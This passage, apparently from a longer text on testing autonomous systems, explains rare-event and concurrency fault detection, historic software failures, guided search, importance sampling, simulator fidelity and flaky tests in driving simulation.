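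This makes faults close to normal operation easier to find. But the amount of testing needed still grows exponentially with the number of steps, and an eight-digit lock would take too many attempts to open. The robot's radar fault appears after only three failed crossings from a fresh start, but each crossing consists of many inputs.

### When the order of a few events is enough

Threads create a similar problem inside the program because their steps can run in a huge number of different orders. If only one of those orders caused a failure, no tester could expect to find it.

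Burckhardt, Kothari and colleagues, in *A Randomized Scheduler with Probabilistic Guarantees of Finding Bugs*, argue that real faults are seldom so well hidden, because they usually involve only a few instructions in a few threads. They define a fault's depth as the smallest number of ordering constraints enough to trigger it. Each constraint requires one step to happen before another, and all the other steps can happen in any order.

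If the robot's planner can read the street map before another thread loads it, the fault has depth 1. The fault in the lid software has depth 2, counting the customer as a thread, because the customer must open the lid after the check and before the motor starts. A deadlock, in which two threads wait for each other forever, also has depth 2 in the simplest case, where one thread holds the camera and needs the map while the other holds the map and needs the camera.

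Choosing the next thread by tossing a coin can be a poor way to find even a depth-1 fault. If the fault appears only when one thread takes 22 steps before the other takes its first, the coin must pick that thread 22 times in a row, which happens about once in 4.2 million runs. Burckhardt and colleagues instead give each thread a random priority and always run the highest-priority thread that isn't waiting for something. With two threads, half of all runs then trigger this fault.

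For deeper faults, their scheduler also lowers the priority of the running thread at a few randomly chosen steps. With n threads, k steps and a fault of depth d, each run has at least a 1/(n × kᵈ⁻¹) chance of triggering the fault. The factor n is needed because one particular thread may need the lowest priority. Each constraint after the first adds a factor of k because a priority change may have to come at exactly the right step. With five threads and 1,000 steps, the minimum chance is 1 in 5 at depth 1, 1 in 5,000 at depth 2 and 1 in 5 million at depth 3. In practice the chance is often higher because there may be several ways to trigger the same fault.

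A careless repair can make a fault harder to find. Suppose a programmer learns that the planner sometimes reads the map too early and adds a flag that means "map loaded", but the loading thread sets the flag just before it finishes. The failure now occurs only if the planner checks the flag after the loading thread sets it and reads the map before loading ends, so the depth has gone from 1 to 2. If the fault stops appearing in tests, the team might well believe it is fixed.

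(Researchers do not all count depth in the same way. *Hitting Families of Schedules for Asynchronous Programs* (2016) counts the events that have to happen in a certain order, so a fault that appears when one event precedes another has depth 2 there and depth 1 in the earlier work.)

Burckhardt and colleagues found all the known faults and two new ones in six benchmark programs, and one fault each in the Mozilla and Internet Explorer browsers. These results support the claim that many faults are shallow, but they can't show how many deep ones remain, because a list of known faults includes only those somebody has found. The Burckhardt scheduler is still in use, as one of four offered by the Java testing tool described in *Fray* (2025).

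The guarantee also assumes that the tester has supplied the right inputs. In a robot, a fault may need both a particular scene and a particular order of threads. If the scene comes up in one run in 10,000 and the order in one run in 5,000, the two coincide in one run in 50 million.

### A system that avoids the test

A tester can't control the whole sequence in an autonomous system, because the software makes some of the choices. Suppose a lock has an eight-digit code, and the tester enters four of the digits while the software picks the other four at random. Even if she knows the whole code, she will get the full sequence on average once in 10,000 attempts. If the software makes the same choices every time, she may never get it.

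Koopman and Wagner give the example of a vehicle that normally takes a wide road rather than an alley. If a team tries to test it in the alley by sending it to an address on the far side, it will take the wide road. This is sensible driving, but the vehicle still needs testing in the alley because one day the wide road will be closed. By the 3/n rule, 3,000 trips through the alley are enough to support a limit of one failure per thousand alley trips. If the vehicle uses the alley on one trip in 1,000, the team needs three million trips in all to get them.

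Professional vehicle testers face this difficulty. For *Thirty-One Challenges in Testing Automated Vehicles*, Beringhoff, Greenyer and colleagues (2022) interviewed 13 experts, ten from industry and three from research institutes, with a median of five years' experience in testing driving functions. Many of them had trouble turning a condition they wanted to test into a scenario that a simulator or test track could run, partly because the vehicle might act to avoid the condition. Thirteen interviews are too few to show how often this happens.

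Testers can get the vehicle into the alley in several ways, but each changes what they are testing. If they close the wide road with cones, the vehicle enters the alley having just detected a roadblock and planned a detour, which may put its software in a different state from an ordinary trip. Starting the test with the vehicle already in the alley removes its recent history, which was enough to change how most of Li and colleagues' autopilots braked.

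Another way is to time the other events in the scene by the robot's position. Suppose the team wants a car to pull out when the robot is halfway across the street. If the car starts at a fixed time and has to arrive within a particular fifth of a second of the robot's crossing, but the robot's departure time varies evenly over two seconds, only one run in ten is useful. Starting the car when the robot reaches the middle makes every run useful.

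This works as long as the conditions are relative. One expert told Beringhoff and colleagues that scripts become especially difficult when something must also happen at a fixed place, such as a lane change at a certain point on the track. The testers then have to predict when the vehicle will arrive, and a new release of its software can make that prediction wrong.

In the same interviews, one expert wanted to chain several scenarios into a continuous run to save time on the test track. This could also partly solve the problem of resets, because the vehicle's memory would stay intact from one scenario to the next. However, it is hard to calculate routes that bring every road user to the right place for the next scenario, and a vehicle that makes an unexpected choice in one scenario may never reach the next.

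### Old events that came back

NASA probably lost the Mars Polar Lander because its software acted on a false landing signal stored earlier in the descent. According to Lowry, in *Software Construction and Analysis Tools for Future Space Missions*, the spacecraft was supposed to turn off its engines when a sensor in one of its legs detected the ground. The jolt of the legs unfolding, about 1.5 kilometres up, could also trigger the sensor, which set a variable in the software. The software began to read that variable at 30 metres, found it already set, and shut down the engines. The fall from that height was enough to destroy the spacecraft.

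The same software at the same height would have kept the engines running if it had no record of the jolt. The team could have seen the problem in a ground test that unfolded the legs, but the sensors were wired wrongly for that test and nobody repeated it after correcting the wiring. The designers also left out a requirement to clear the variable before using it, because they had not realised that the legs would bounce.

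The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine controlled largely by software, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, and some of them died. In two of the accidents, at a hospital in Texas, the operator selected X-rays when the patient needed electrons. She moved the cursor back and corrected the entry within about eight seconds, while the machine was still setting its magnets. Part of the software did not register the correction, so the machine fired a beam at X-ray strength without the metal parts that should have been in its path.

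A slow typist could not trigger this fault, so it became more likely as operators gained experience. The hospital's physicist and the operator reproduced it only after practising until they could enter the data fast enough. The manufacturer had claimed 2,700 hours of testing, but further questioning revealed that this meant hours of use.

Another overdose, in Washington State, involved a variable that went up by one each time the software repeated a setup check. The variable could hold only 256 values, so it returned to zero at every 256th repetition, and the software skipped a safety check when the variable was zero. If the operator pressed a button at that moment, the beam could fire with the equipment in the wrong position. A test that pressed the button once, at a random repetition, would have missed the fault 255 times out of 256.

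### Threads that met at the wrong moment

Before Deep Space 1 launched, Lowry's group at NASA did an unusually thorough search for ordering faults in its Remote Agent software. They built a model of parts of the code, ran a model checker on it, and found five previously unknown bugs, many of which could have caused a deadlock.

Soon after the experiment began in space in May 1999, the software deadlocked anyway because it lacked a critical section, a stretch of code that other threads must not interrupt. One thread checked for new events and found none. Before it went to sleep, another thread announced a new event, so the first thread slept waiting for an announcement that had already been made. This deadlock requires only that the announcement come after the check and before the sleep, but the gap between them is very short.

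The fault was in a subsystem that the model checker had not examined. The Remote Agent team then challenged Lowry's group to find it in the subsystem's 10,000 lines of code over a weekend, without telling them what it was. The group found it by reading the code and using the model checker. The fault was almost identical to one of the five the group had found before launch, so searching the whole program for the same pattern would probably have prevented the failure.

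On another NASA mission, Mars Pathfinder, the fault appeared only when events happened in a certain order and the resulting delay lasted long enough. In July 1997, the spacecraft's computer kept restarting and losing scientific data. A high-priority task was waiting for a low-priority weather task to finish when an interrupt woke the communications task, which kept the high-priority task from running. If the delay lasted too long, a timer meant to catch hung software restarted the computer. Lowry reports that, in hindsight, people judged the fault impossible to detect with black-box testing. An engineer had left the standard protection against such delays out of the high-priority task to make it run faster.

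An ordering fault also helped a local power failure in Ohio grow into the North American blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected about 50 million people. At the electricity company FirstEnergy, two processes in the alarm software wrote to the same data at once. The damaged data sent the alarm program into an endless loop, and the control room stopped receiving alarms. Nobody realised this, so operators did not know how serious the situation was as one power line after another failed.

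The software's supplier, General Electric, said that its installations had run for more than three million hours without triggering the bug. By the 3/n rule, that is good evidence for a failure rate below one per million hours, or one per 114 years for a single installation. The claim may well have been true, but those hours were mostly quiet and included few days when many things went wrong at once, which is when the alarms were most needed.

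### When the sequence was not the main problem

The first Ariane 5 rocket destroyed itself about 40 seconds after launch in 1996, and its failure can be described as a long chain of events. Software from Ariane 4 tried to store a number related to the rocket's horizontal speed in 16 bits, but the number was too big. The main unit and its backup both failed this way. The rocket's computer then interpreted the error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

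A normal flight was enough to start this chain, without any rare sequence of inputs, because Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed much faster than Ariane 4. Lowry notes that the full flight control system was not adequately tested. One realistic simulation of the new rocket's path, with the real software in the loop, would probably have exposed the fault. The calculation was not needed after lift-off, but the developers had kept it running in case of a delayed launch, and nobody had required it to work on the new trajectory.

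The collision that led to the end of Cruise's driverless taxi service in San Francisco is a mixed case. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and stopped. The Cruise car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. The car was programmed to pull over after a side impact, so it moved off again and dragged her about 6 metres.

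A tester would have needed considerable imagination to think of the whole sequence. But the harm in the last few metres depended on a simpler omission, as nothing required the car to establish where the person was before it moved. Testers could have found this missing requirement by asking what the car should do after any collision with a pedestrian, whatever led to it. Cruise recalled the software in its 950 cars and changed it so that a car would stay where it was after a crash of this kind.

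In October 2025, the US road safety regulator opened an investigation into Waymo after one of its cars passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop sign extended. The car stopped beside it, then drove round the front of the bus and past the sign while children were getting off. Waymo said that the lights and the sign had not been visible from the car's angle of approach. In December, the company announced a recall to change how its software behaves around school buses.

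The requirement here was clearly that drivers stay stopped until the bus has finished. The car met it for the first few seconds, so a test that ended as soon as the car stopped would have recorded a pass.

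## Can rare failures be found faster than by chance?

A tester who waits for a dangerous sequence of events to occur by chance may need millions of runs. In a simulator, she can make such sequences more common, but she first has to decide what she wants to learn. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2021) separates three tasks: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, and estimating the probability of failure. The first two help engineers fix the software, while the third helps whoever must decide whether to deploy it.

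The number of failures found in a search doesn't show how often they occur in use. If one team finds 50 collisions in a week of searching and another team, with a different robot, finds two, the first robot may still be safer. Its team may have searched better, or all 50 collisions may need a driver to do something that happens once in a century. An estimate such as one collision per million crossings measures frequency, but it doesn't show anyone what to repair.

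### Breaking parts on purpose

In fault injection, the tester deliberately causes a fault and watches how the rest of the system responds. She can freeze the radar, delay a message between two threads, or flip one bit in memory. If the radar freezes by itself once in 10,000 hours, she would have to run the robot for more than a year to see it happen once. In a simulator that takes 30 seconds per crossing, she can freeze it a thousand times in a little over eight hours.

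Suppose the robot fails to stop safely in 10 of those 1,000 runs. Multiplying that 1% by one freeze per 10,000 hours gives about one dangerous failure per million hours. The accuracy of this estimate depends on how closely the injected freezes resemble real ones. If real radars freeze mostly in heavy rain, when the camera also performs worst, 1% is probably too low.

The tester also has to think of the fault. If someone had simulated a descent of the Mars Polar Lander and switched on its leg sensor early, the engines would probably have shut down at 30 metres, as they did on Mars. But the designers hadn't realised that the legs would bounce, so they had no particular reason to try it.

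Trying every combination soon becomes impractical here too. With 20 faults, 60 possible start times for each, and the 24 street scenes on the team's first list, there are 28,800 runs, which take ten days. With two different faults in each run, there are 16.4 million combinations, which take nearly 16 years.

### Following a danger score

Some runs pass more narrowly than others, and a search can use that difference to look for failures. If the robot must stay at least one metre from every moving car, a run's score can be the robot's smallest distance from a moving car, minus one metre. A closest approach of 9 metres scores 8, one of 3 metres scores 2, and a negative score means failure. A guided search runs a batch of scenarios, keeps those with the lowest scores, combines and slightly alters them, and runs the new batch.

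Guiding the search with a score can save an enormous amount of work, just as the eight-digit lock becomes easy to open if it displays its state. But if the score stays the same until the moment of failure, the search is no better than guessing. For example, scoring tests by the distance to the nearest car would not help find the robot's radar restart, because that distance does not reflect that the robot has turned back twice and is one more failed crossing away from a restart.

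Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate even a sensible score. Suppose two aircraft fail a safety rule if they are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at once. A common way to score such a rule is to take the larger of the two margins, where each margin is the separation minus its limit. Aircraft 2,000 feet apart horizontally then score 1,500 whether they are 150 feet apart in height or at the same height.

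*Efficient Safety Testing of Autonomous Vehicles via Adaptive Search over Crash-Derived Scenarios* (Zhou, 2025) applies a guided search to Apollo, the Chinese autopilot that Li and colleagues also tested. The search started from reconstructions of real crashes in China and used a form of simulated annealing, which sometimes moves to a safer scenario to avoid getting stuck near a mildly dangerous one. It covered 84% of the safety-critical scenarios, including 97% of the crashes and 92% of the near-crashes, and did substantially better than random testing or a genetic algorithm. (The overall figure is lower than the other two, so it presumably includes a third, milder kind of scenario.) Calculating these percentages requires knowing how many dangerous scenarios there are, which is feasible for a limited set of crash types but not for everything that can happen on a road.

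### The most likely way to fail

A search for collisions alone will often find uninformative ones. An oncoming car can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no autonomous vehicle can do much to avoid it. Most of the accidents that AV-Fuzzer produced, for instance, were the other vehicles' fault.

Adaptive stress testing looks for the most likely failure instead. A learning program controls the surroundings and earns a reward for causing a failure. The reward is larger when the events leading to the failure are ordinary. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a system that warns pilots of a possible collision and tells them to climb or descend. A near-collision meant that two aircraft came within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically of each other. The simulated pilots obeyed the first instruction after five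 seconds. Until then, the learning program chose their manoeuvres from those allowed by a statistical model based on radar records.

It did so through seeds. A seed is a number that fixes a simulator's random draws, so choosing the seed for one second of flight settles what the pilots do in that second. For each pair of aircraft, the search went like this:

1. The program puts both aircraft back in their starting positions.
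2. For each second, it either reuses a seed that it has tried at this point or draws a new one. It lets in new seeds slowly, so a point that it has visited 100 times has about 25.
3. When it reuses a seed, it picks the one with the highest total of two numbers: the average score of earlier runs that used this seed here, and a bonus for seeds it has seldom tried.
4. On reaching a point that it has never visited, it adds the point to its records and draws the remaining seeds at random until the encounter ends.
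5. It scores the run and updates the averages for the seeds it chose along the way.

After 2,000 rounds, the program returns the seeds of its best run, and an engineer can replay them to watch the failure.

The score adds up the natural logarithms of the probabilities of the pilots' actions in each second, which gives the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence. For example, if three seconds have probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.2, the sequence has a probability of 0.01, and the logarithms add up to −4.6. At the end, the program adds a fixed reward if there was a near-collision, or subtracts the closest distance between the aircraft if there wasn't. The program is therefore rewarded first for bringing the aircraft together, and then for finding a more probable way to do it.

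Seeds also let testers return to any moment in a simulated flight without having saved it. Lee and colleagues had ACAS X only as a finished program whose memory they couldn't access, so they couldn't save a flight halfway through. They could instead replay the same seeds from the start, which works only if the same seeds always produce exactly the same flight.

The search found near-collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft. Random simulation of such encounters, with the same computing time, found none. In one of the 18, the system told a pilot to climb, but the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds before he responded. He was then below the other aircraft, and climbed towards it.

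With three aircraft, the search found near-collisions in 25 of 100 encounters. In several of these, the aircraft coordinated in pairs on which should climb, and all three received contradictory messages. Normally one aircraft would stay level while the others went round it, but all three got the same instruction. Although the developers already knew about this problem, rediscovering it is decent evidence that the search can find real faults.

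The 18% is not a failure rate, because the search was looking for near-collisions. In random simulations of nearly six million encounters from the same traffic model, a later prototype had a near-collision about once in 5,700 encounters, roughly a thousandth of the share found by the search. Counts from a search are more useful for comparing two systems, if both are searched in the same way. Lee and colleagues ran ACAS X and its predecessor, TCAS, side by side and looked for cases in which only one failed. Out of 2,700 starting positions, they found cases in which only ACAS X failed from 10 and cases in which only TCAS failed from 22.

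The method requires the probability of each disturbance, which is often unknown. Moss, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Vehicle Risk Assessment*, point out that many simulators don't supply these probabilities, and that errors in a camera image involve too many values to search directly. They instead modelled errors in the output of the car's perception software, such as the position of another vehicle, and estimated their probabilities from simulation runs. This makes the search manageable, but which failure counts as most likely then depends on the fitted model.

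### Making danger common and then correcting for it

Importance sampling estimates a failure rate from runs in which dangerous situations are deliberately made more common than in reality. The tester then weights each run to correct for the difference.

Suppose another car makes a dangerous cut-in, squeezing into the lane just ahead, with a probability of 10⁻⁴ in any minute of driving, and 1 in 100 of these cut-ins causes a crash. The probability of a crash is then 10⁻⁶ per minute. If a tester estimates an event's probability p by simulating n ordinary minutes of driving, the estimate has a typical relative error of √((1 − p)/(np)). Reducing that error to 10% for crashes takes about 10⁸ runs, or 95 years at 30 seconds per run.

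If she simulates only minutes that contain a cut-in, p is 0.01 and she needs 0.99/(0.01 × 0.01) = 9,900 runs. She counts each crash as 10⁻⁴ of a crash and divides the total by 9,900, which on average gives the right answer, 10⁻⁶. She sees about 100 crashes either way, but the simulation takes about three and a half days instead of 95 years.

A run's weight is its real probability divided by the probability that the tester generates it. If she puts a cut-in into half of her runs, cut-ins occur 5,000 times as often as in reality, so each of those runs gets a weight of 1/5,000. The other runs each get a weight of about 2.

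The 10% covers only random sampling error in the simulations. The cut-in rate of 10⁻⁴ per minute must also be measured, and getting it to within 10% takes about 100 real cut-ins, or a million minutes of recorded driving. That is a hundredth of the driving needed to measure the crash rate directly. However, if crashes come from the worst 1% of cut-ins, those million minutes contain only about one such cut-in. If cut-ins are really twice as common as she thinks, and the simulated brakes grip so much better than real ones that the true chance of a crash is 3% instead of 1%, the real crash rate is six times her estimate. Running more simulations would reduce the sampling error but correct neither of these mistakes.

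She will also be wrong if the car has a second way to fail. Suppose it also crashes once in a million minutes because it misses pedestrians in dark clothing, and this never happens during a cut-in. The true crash rate is then 2 × 10⁻⁶ per minute, but her 9,900 cut-ins still give an estimate of 10⁻⁶ with an error of 10%. Adding 10,000 minutes of ordinary traffic would hardly help, since they have only a 1% chance of including the other crash. She would need to suspect the second failure before she could make it common enough in her tests to measure.

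### The curse of rarity

Long scenes make the weights unreliable. Suppose drivers brake hard in 1% of seconds, and the tester raises this to 50% throughout a 20-second scene. Each second with hard braking multiplies the run's weight by 0.02, and each second without it multiplies the weight by 1.98. A run with no hard braking gets a weight of about 860,000, while a run with hard braking in half the seconds gets a weight close to zero. The weights should average 1, but they vary so much that the tester would need about 70 million runs to get an average within 10% of 1. If the tester raises the braking rate in only one of the 20 seconds, 96 runs are enough.

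The tester therefore has to know which second of a test to change and, in traffic, which car's behaviour to change. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment*, Feng, Yan and colleagues (2021) trained simulated cars to behave normally most of the time and make a hostile manoeuvre only at selected moments. They reported that this greatly reduced the number of test miles without biasing the estimate.

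Two years later, *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles* (Feng, Sun and colleagues, 2023) improved the training of those cars by discarding every moment that wasn't critical to safety. It reported that the resulting tests were 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary simulated driving. It also described tests of a real car on tracks with virtual traffic. If the same gain applied to deaths, RAND's 11 billion miles would shrink to between 110,000 and 11 million simulated miles.

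Liu and Feng, two of the researchers, explain in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles* (2024) why discarding data should help. They argue that deep learning does badly on rare events because ordinary data obscure them. Suppose each recorded moment shifts a network's weights by one unit. A million ordinary moments shift them in random directions, for a typical total of about a thousand units one way or the other. The one dangerous moment among them adds a single unit in a useful direction, too little to notice. Discarding the ordinary moments removes the random shifts and leaves only the useful one.

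Liu and Feng prove a version of this. If ordinary moments contribute nothing on average, and pushes are about as large in both kinds of moment, then keeping data in which only one moment in a million matters makes the variance of the training signal at least a million times larger. They describe the variance as growing exponentially with rarity, which sounds worse than it is. They measure rarity by its number of zeros, so events that are ten times rarer simply make the variance ten times larger. It is still an awkward result for developers, because every improvement in a car's safety leaves fewer dangerous moments from which to improve it further. (Waymo's record suggests that developers can get a long way regardless.)

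Later work has focused on making the simulated traffic realistic. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) describes a crash-rate test that changes the behaviour of one vehicle at a time, leaves the rest of the traffic natural, and weights the results. A follow-up, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (2026), notes that dangerous events in such traffic may be rarer than on real roads, because recordings of normal driving contain so few of them. The proposed correction adjusts how often each kind of human error occurs until the simulated crashes match the real statistics. This assumes that the number of crashes caused by an error is proportional to how often people make it. That is reasonable for crashes that require one mistake, but if two drivers have to make the same mistake at once,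 doubling its frequency makes the crash four times as common.

### A fast simulator and an accurate one

Simulators trade speed against accuracy. A fast one may give the driving software the exact position of every pedestrian, while an accurate one makes the software infer it from simulated laser or camera data. In *SimFusion*, Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues (2026) combine the two. They first ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator and trained a classifier to predict, from a scenario's settings, whether the two would agree on pass or fail. A guided search then sends a scenario to the fast simulator only if the classifier is at least 80% confident that the two simulators agree.

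They tested two driving systems, Autoware Mini and FrenetiX, and gave every method the same time. The table shows the average number of failures per search that the accurate simulator confirmed. (The third method ran only the accurate simulator, but skipped scenarios whose result a trained model could predict confidently.)

| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Accurate simulator only | Accurate simulator with predictions | SimFusion |
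|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing, 3 hours | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Car cutting in, 2.5 hours | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Motorway lane change, 6 hours | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

SimFusion found 2.1 times as many failures as the accurate simulator alone. This comparison excludes the time needed to train the classifier, which was 7.4 hours for the pedestrian scenario. When Sorokin and colleagues spread this time over six searches, SimFusion still did better. A team that wanted only one search could instead run the accurate simulator for the full 10.4 hours of training and searching, and would find about 264 failures if it kept finding them at the same rate.

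The fast simulator's results are more worrying. It agreed with the accurate one on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX, but almost entirely on passes, with both reporting a failure in only 1.7% of scenarios. Sorokin and colleagues write that the fast simulator missed failures more often than it raised false alarms, but the percentages they give imply the reverse. A guided search makes such errors worse because it favors scenarios that look dangerous in the simulator, including those that look dangerous only because the simulator is wrong. In the cut-in scenario, the search that used only the fast simulator ran about 600 tests each time and never found a failure that the accurate simulator confirmed.

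SimFusion also missed failures. Sorokin and colleagues used the accurate simulator to rerun a sample of the scenarios that had passed in the fast one, and 20% of the pedestrian scenarios and 16% of the lane-change scenarios failed.

They also sorted the failures into groups of similar ones, to check that the search wasn't repeatedly finding the same fault. In the pedestrian scenario, SimFusion found failures in 94% of the groups, compared with 60% for the accurate simulator alone, though its failures were spread less evenly among them. But the groups include only failures that at least one method found, so a kind of failure that every method missed would not lower any method's score.

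### Edge cases from a language model

All these searches vary only the quantities that somebody has listed. In the pedestrian scenario, these are the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, and the distance at which the pedestrian starts to cross. A search over them cannot find a failure that happens only when the pedestrian turns back, for example to pick up a dropped glove.

A language model can suggest events such as a dropped glove because its training text describes them. Hodge, Paterson and Alexander (2026), in *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios*, use one to propose scenarios for autonomous robots from written descriptions of the robot, its requirements and its surroundings. A second language model criticises each proposal, and the first revises it. The scenario then runs in a simulator. If the results show an edge case, the program generates similar scenarios.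 Otherwise, it generates a different one. The system runs on a laptop, and Hodge and colleagues report that it found more edge cases and hazards than the simpler generators they compared it with.

Language models can add scenarios to the list, but testing still depends on having a list. The model describes each scenario in a fixed format, and the simulator can run only what its makers have built. If the simulator can't represent a mattress lying in the road, somebody has to add one, and guess how it reflects radar, before the scenario can be run. The proposed scenarios also come without probabilities. A language model may suggest a fallen mattress because people write about them rather than because they are common, so its scenarios can reveal faults but can't be used to estimate how often the robot will fail.

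### Simulated pictures and real brakes

Even the accurate simulator in these comparisons is only a stand-in for the road. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, tried to find out which part of the stand-in causes the trouble. They drove a small model car round indoor tracks with obstacles, using two kinds of driving software, and repeated the same tests in four ways:

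- Both the car and its surroundings were simulated.
- The real car moved round the room, but its software received simulated sensor data.
- The real car used its own sensors, and a computer added virtual obstacles to their data.
- Everything was real.

Differences in what the software saw changed its behaviour more than differences in how the car moved. The third arrangement came closest to real driving and reproduced real failures best. A developer who puts a real car on a test track but feeds it simulated pictures may therefore be fixing the smaller part of the problem. This is less certain for a full-sized car at 100 kilometres an hour on a wet road, where tyres and brakes matter far more than for a model car in a laboratory. The obstacles also stood still, so the tests couldn't show whether simulated people behave like real ones.

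### When the search finds nothing

Lee and colleagues' search found no near-collision in 82 of the 100 encounters between two aircraft. They say that either no near-collision was reachable from those starting positions or the search missed it. In a separate trial, the program found more near-collisions the longer it ran, so at least some of its unsuccessful searches had stopped too early.

If 9,900 randomly drawn cut-ins had produced no crash, the 3/n bound would put the chance of a crash in a cut-in below about 0.03%, and the contribution of cut-ins to the overall crash rate below about 3 × 10⁻⁸ per minute. A guided search gives no such bound, because it chooses each run based on earlier ones, using a score that may lead it away from crashes.

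The tester can check the search by planting faults. If she puts 20 known faults into the robot's software, one at a time, and the search finds 19 of them, she has some reason to trust it when it finds nothing. But this holds only for faults like the ones she planted. If all 20 make the robot misjudge a distance, she still doesn't know whether the search would have found the radar restart.

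## Why can the same test end differently each time?

A tester who finds a fault will want to reproduce it. Lee and colleagues could do this with ACAS X because the same seeds always produced the same simulated flight. Many test set-ups are not repeatable in this way. The robot may cross safely in one run and hit a parked bicycle in the next, even though the scene and the software are the same. Engineers call a test flaky if it can pass or fail when neither the test nor the software has changed.

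### Where the differences come from

Deliberate randomness is the simplest cause. Suppose the robot's planner draws 100 random paths and takes the best one, and only 3% of such paths fit between a litter bin and a wall. In about 4.8% of runs, none of the 100 fits and the robot gets stuck. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (Valle, Ali and Arrieta, 2026) describes an industrial program that decides which lift answers each call in a busy building. The program uses a genetic algorithm, which starts from random solutions and repeatedly mixes and alters the better ones. It can therefore send a different lift each time, even though the simulated building always behaves the same way.

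A program's timing can vary even when it makes no random choices. Valle and colleagues also tested the Leo Rover, a small wheeled robot that a neural network steers by camera. The time the network takes to process a picture depends on how busy the computer is, and messages between parts of the program arrive with varying delays. Suppose the delivery robot's planner runs every 50 milliseconds. It can use a new picture if the vision software finishes in 48 milliseconds, but if the software takes 52, the planner has to use the previous picture, in which a car approaching at 30 kilometres an hour is about 40 centimetres further away.

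Even a sum can come out differently from one run to the next, because computers round numbers and the order of addition can affect the rounding. A computer that keeps seven digits rounds 1,000,000 + 0.4 to 1,000,000, so adding 0.4 twice changes nothing. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and the total rounds to 1,000,001. A program that adds the numbers in the same order on the same hardware makes the same error every time, as *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) points out. But a graphics processor splits a long sum among many cores, and their results may arrive in a different order on the next run, which can change the total.

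On a real street, sensor noise adds much larger differences. The radar's estimate of a car's distance may be 20 centimetres too long in one run and 10 too short in the next. In a simulator, the noise usually comes from a random number generator, so a tester who fixes the seed gets the same errors in every run.

Many driving simulators also vary between runs because they use game engines, the software that moves objects and draws pictures in video games. A game engine repeatedly updates the physics and draws a picture. To keep up on slow computers, it may set the length of each physics step to the time the last picture took, which affects where objects end up. Suppose a car brakes from 10 metres a second at 5 metres per second squared, and a simple engine moves it during each step at the speed it had when the step began. The car should stop after 10 metres, but it stops after 10.25 metres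 with steps of 0.05 seconds and after 10.5 metres with steps of 0.1 seconds. A busy computer can therefore change the braking distance by 25 centimetres.

### A thousand repeats of one junction

Chance and colleagues measured how much the Carla simulator, which runs on a game engine, varies when the same scene is repeated. They set up six scenes at a T-junction, gave every car and pedestrian a fixed route, and ran each scene 1,000 times. They fixed the physics step at 0.05 seconds and ran other programs to vary the load on the computer. They wanted positions to spread by no more than 1 centimetre. The table shows the largest spread they found.

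| Scene | All results | Before any collision, computer at most 75% busy |
|---|---|---|
| Two cars, no collision | 3 cm | 0.7 cm |
| Two cars that collide | 31 cm | 0.98 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, no collision | 7 cm | 0.05 cm |
| Two cars and a pedestrian, one car hits the pedestrian | 59 cm | almost 0 |
| Two pedestrians, with or without a collision | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The effect of a busy computer is a problem for anyone who wants billions of simulated runs, because the cheapest way to get them is to keep every processor fully loaded. Collisions had an odder effect. Five seconds after a car hit the pedestrian, the position of the second car also began to vary between runs, although that car was not involved in the collision.

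Chance and colleagues suggest that testers consider ending each test at the first collision. That makes the results more repeatable, but it would hide failures like that of the Cruise car that hit a pedestrian, stopped, and then dragged her. The Carla simulator wouldn't have shown the dragging anyway, because it deletes pedestrians after a car hits them.

The standard deviation in the table can also be too small to reveal rare differences. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs matched almost perfectly and three were about 10 centimetres off, which gives a standard deviation of only about half a centimetre. A simulator can therefore meet the 1-centimetre limit and still occasionally put a car 10 centimetres from its usual place. A tester who made only 100 runs in that trial would have had a 74% chance of seeing no such difference.

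### From a centimetre to a different manoeuvre

A difference of ten centimetres between two runs often has no lasting effect. If a car is slightly too far left in its lane in one run, the steering brings it back, and the runs become more alike again. But a decision can turn a tiny difference into a large one. The robot crosses if an approaching car at 30 kilometres an hour is at least 50 metres away, so it crosses at 50.01 metres and waits at 49.99. Two seconds later, the robot is 2 metres into the road in the first run and still on the kerb in the second. The driver brakes only in the first run, and every later decision starts from a different scene.

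In *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments* (2025), Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin measured how often this changes test results. They tested TransFuser++, a driving system in which a neural network turns camera and laser data into steering, throttle and braking. Because its weights were frozen and the researchers could control its randomness, they attributed any variation to the simulator. They split 25 long routes from a standard Carla benchmark into 128 scenarios of about five minutes each and ran every scenario ten times.

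After each run, they counted eight kinds of violation, such as colliding with vehicles, running red lights and failing to finish the route in time. A scenario was potentially flaky if its counts differed between any two of its ten runs, as happened in 40 of the 128 scenarios (31.3%). Of these, 28 had two different results, ten had three, one had four and one had five.

The scenario with four results took place at a four-way junction, where the tested car met a red car:

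- In one run, neither car could move, and the test recorded a blocked vehicle.
- In another, the tested car got through safely.
- In a third, it tried to get through and hit the red car.
- In a fourth, the two cars blocked each other and held up traffic, then the tested car pushed on and hit both the red car and a motorcyclist.

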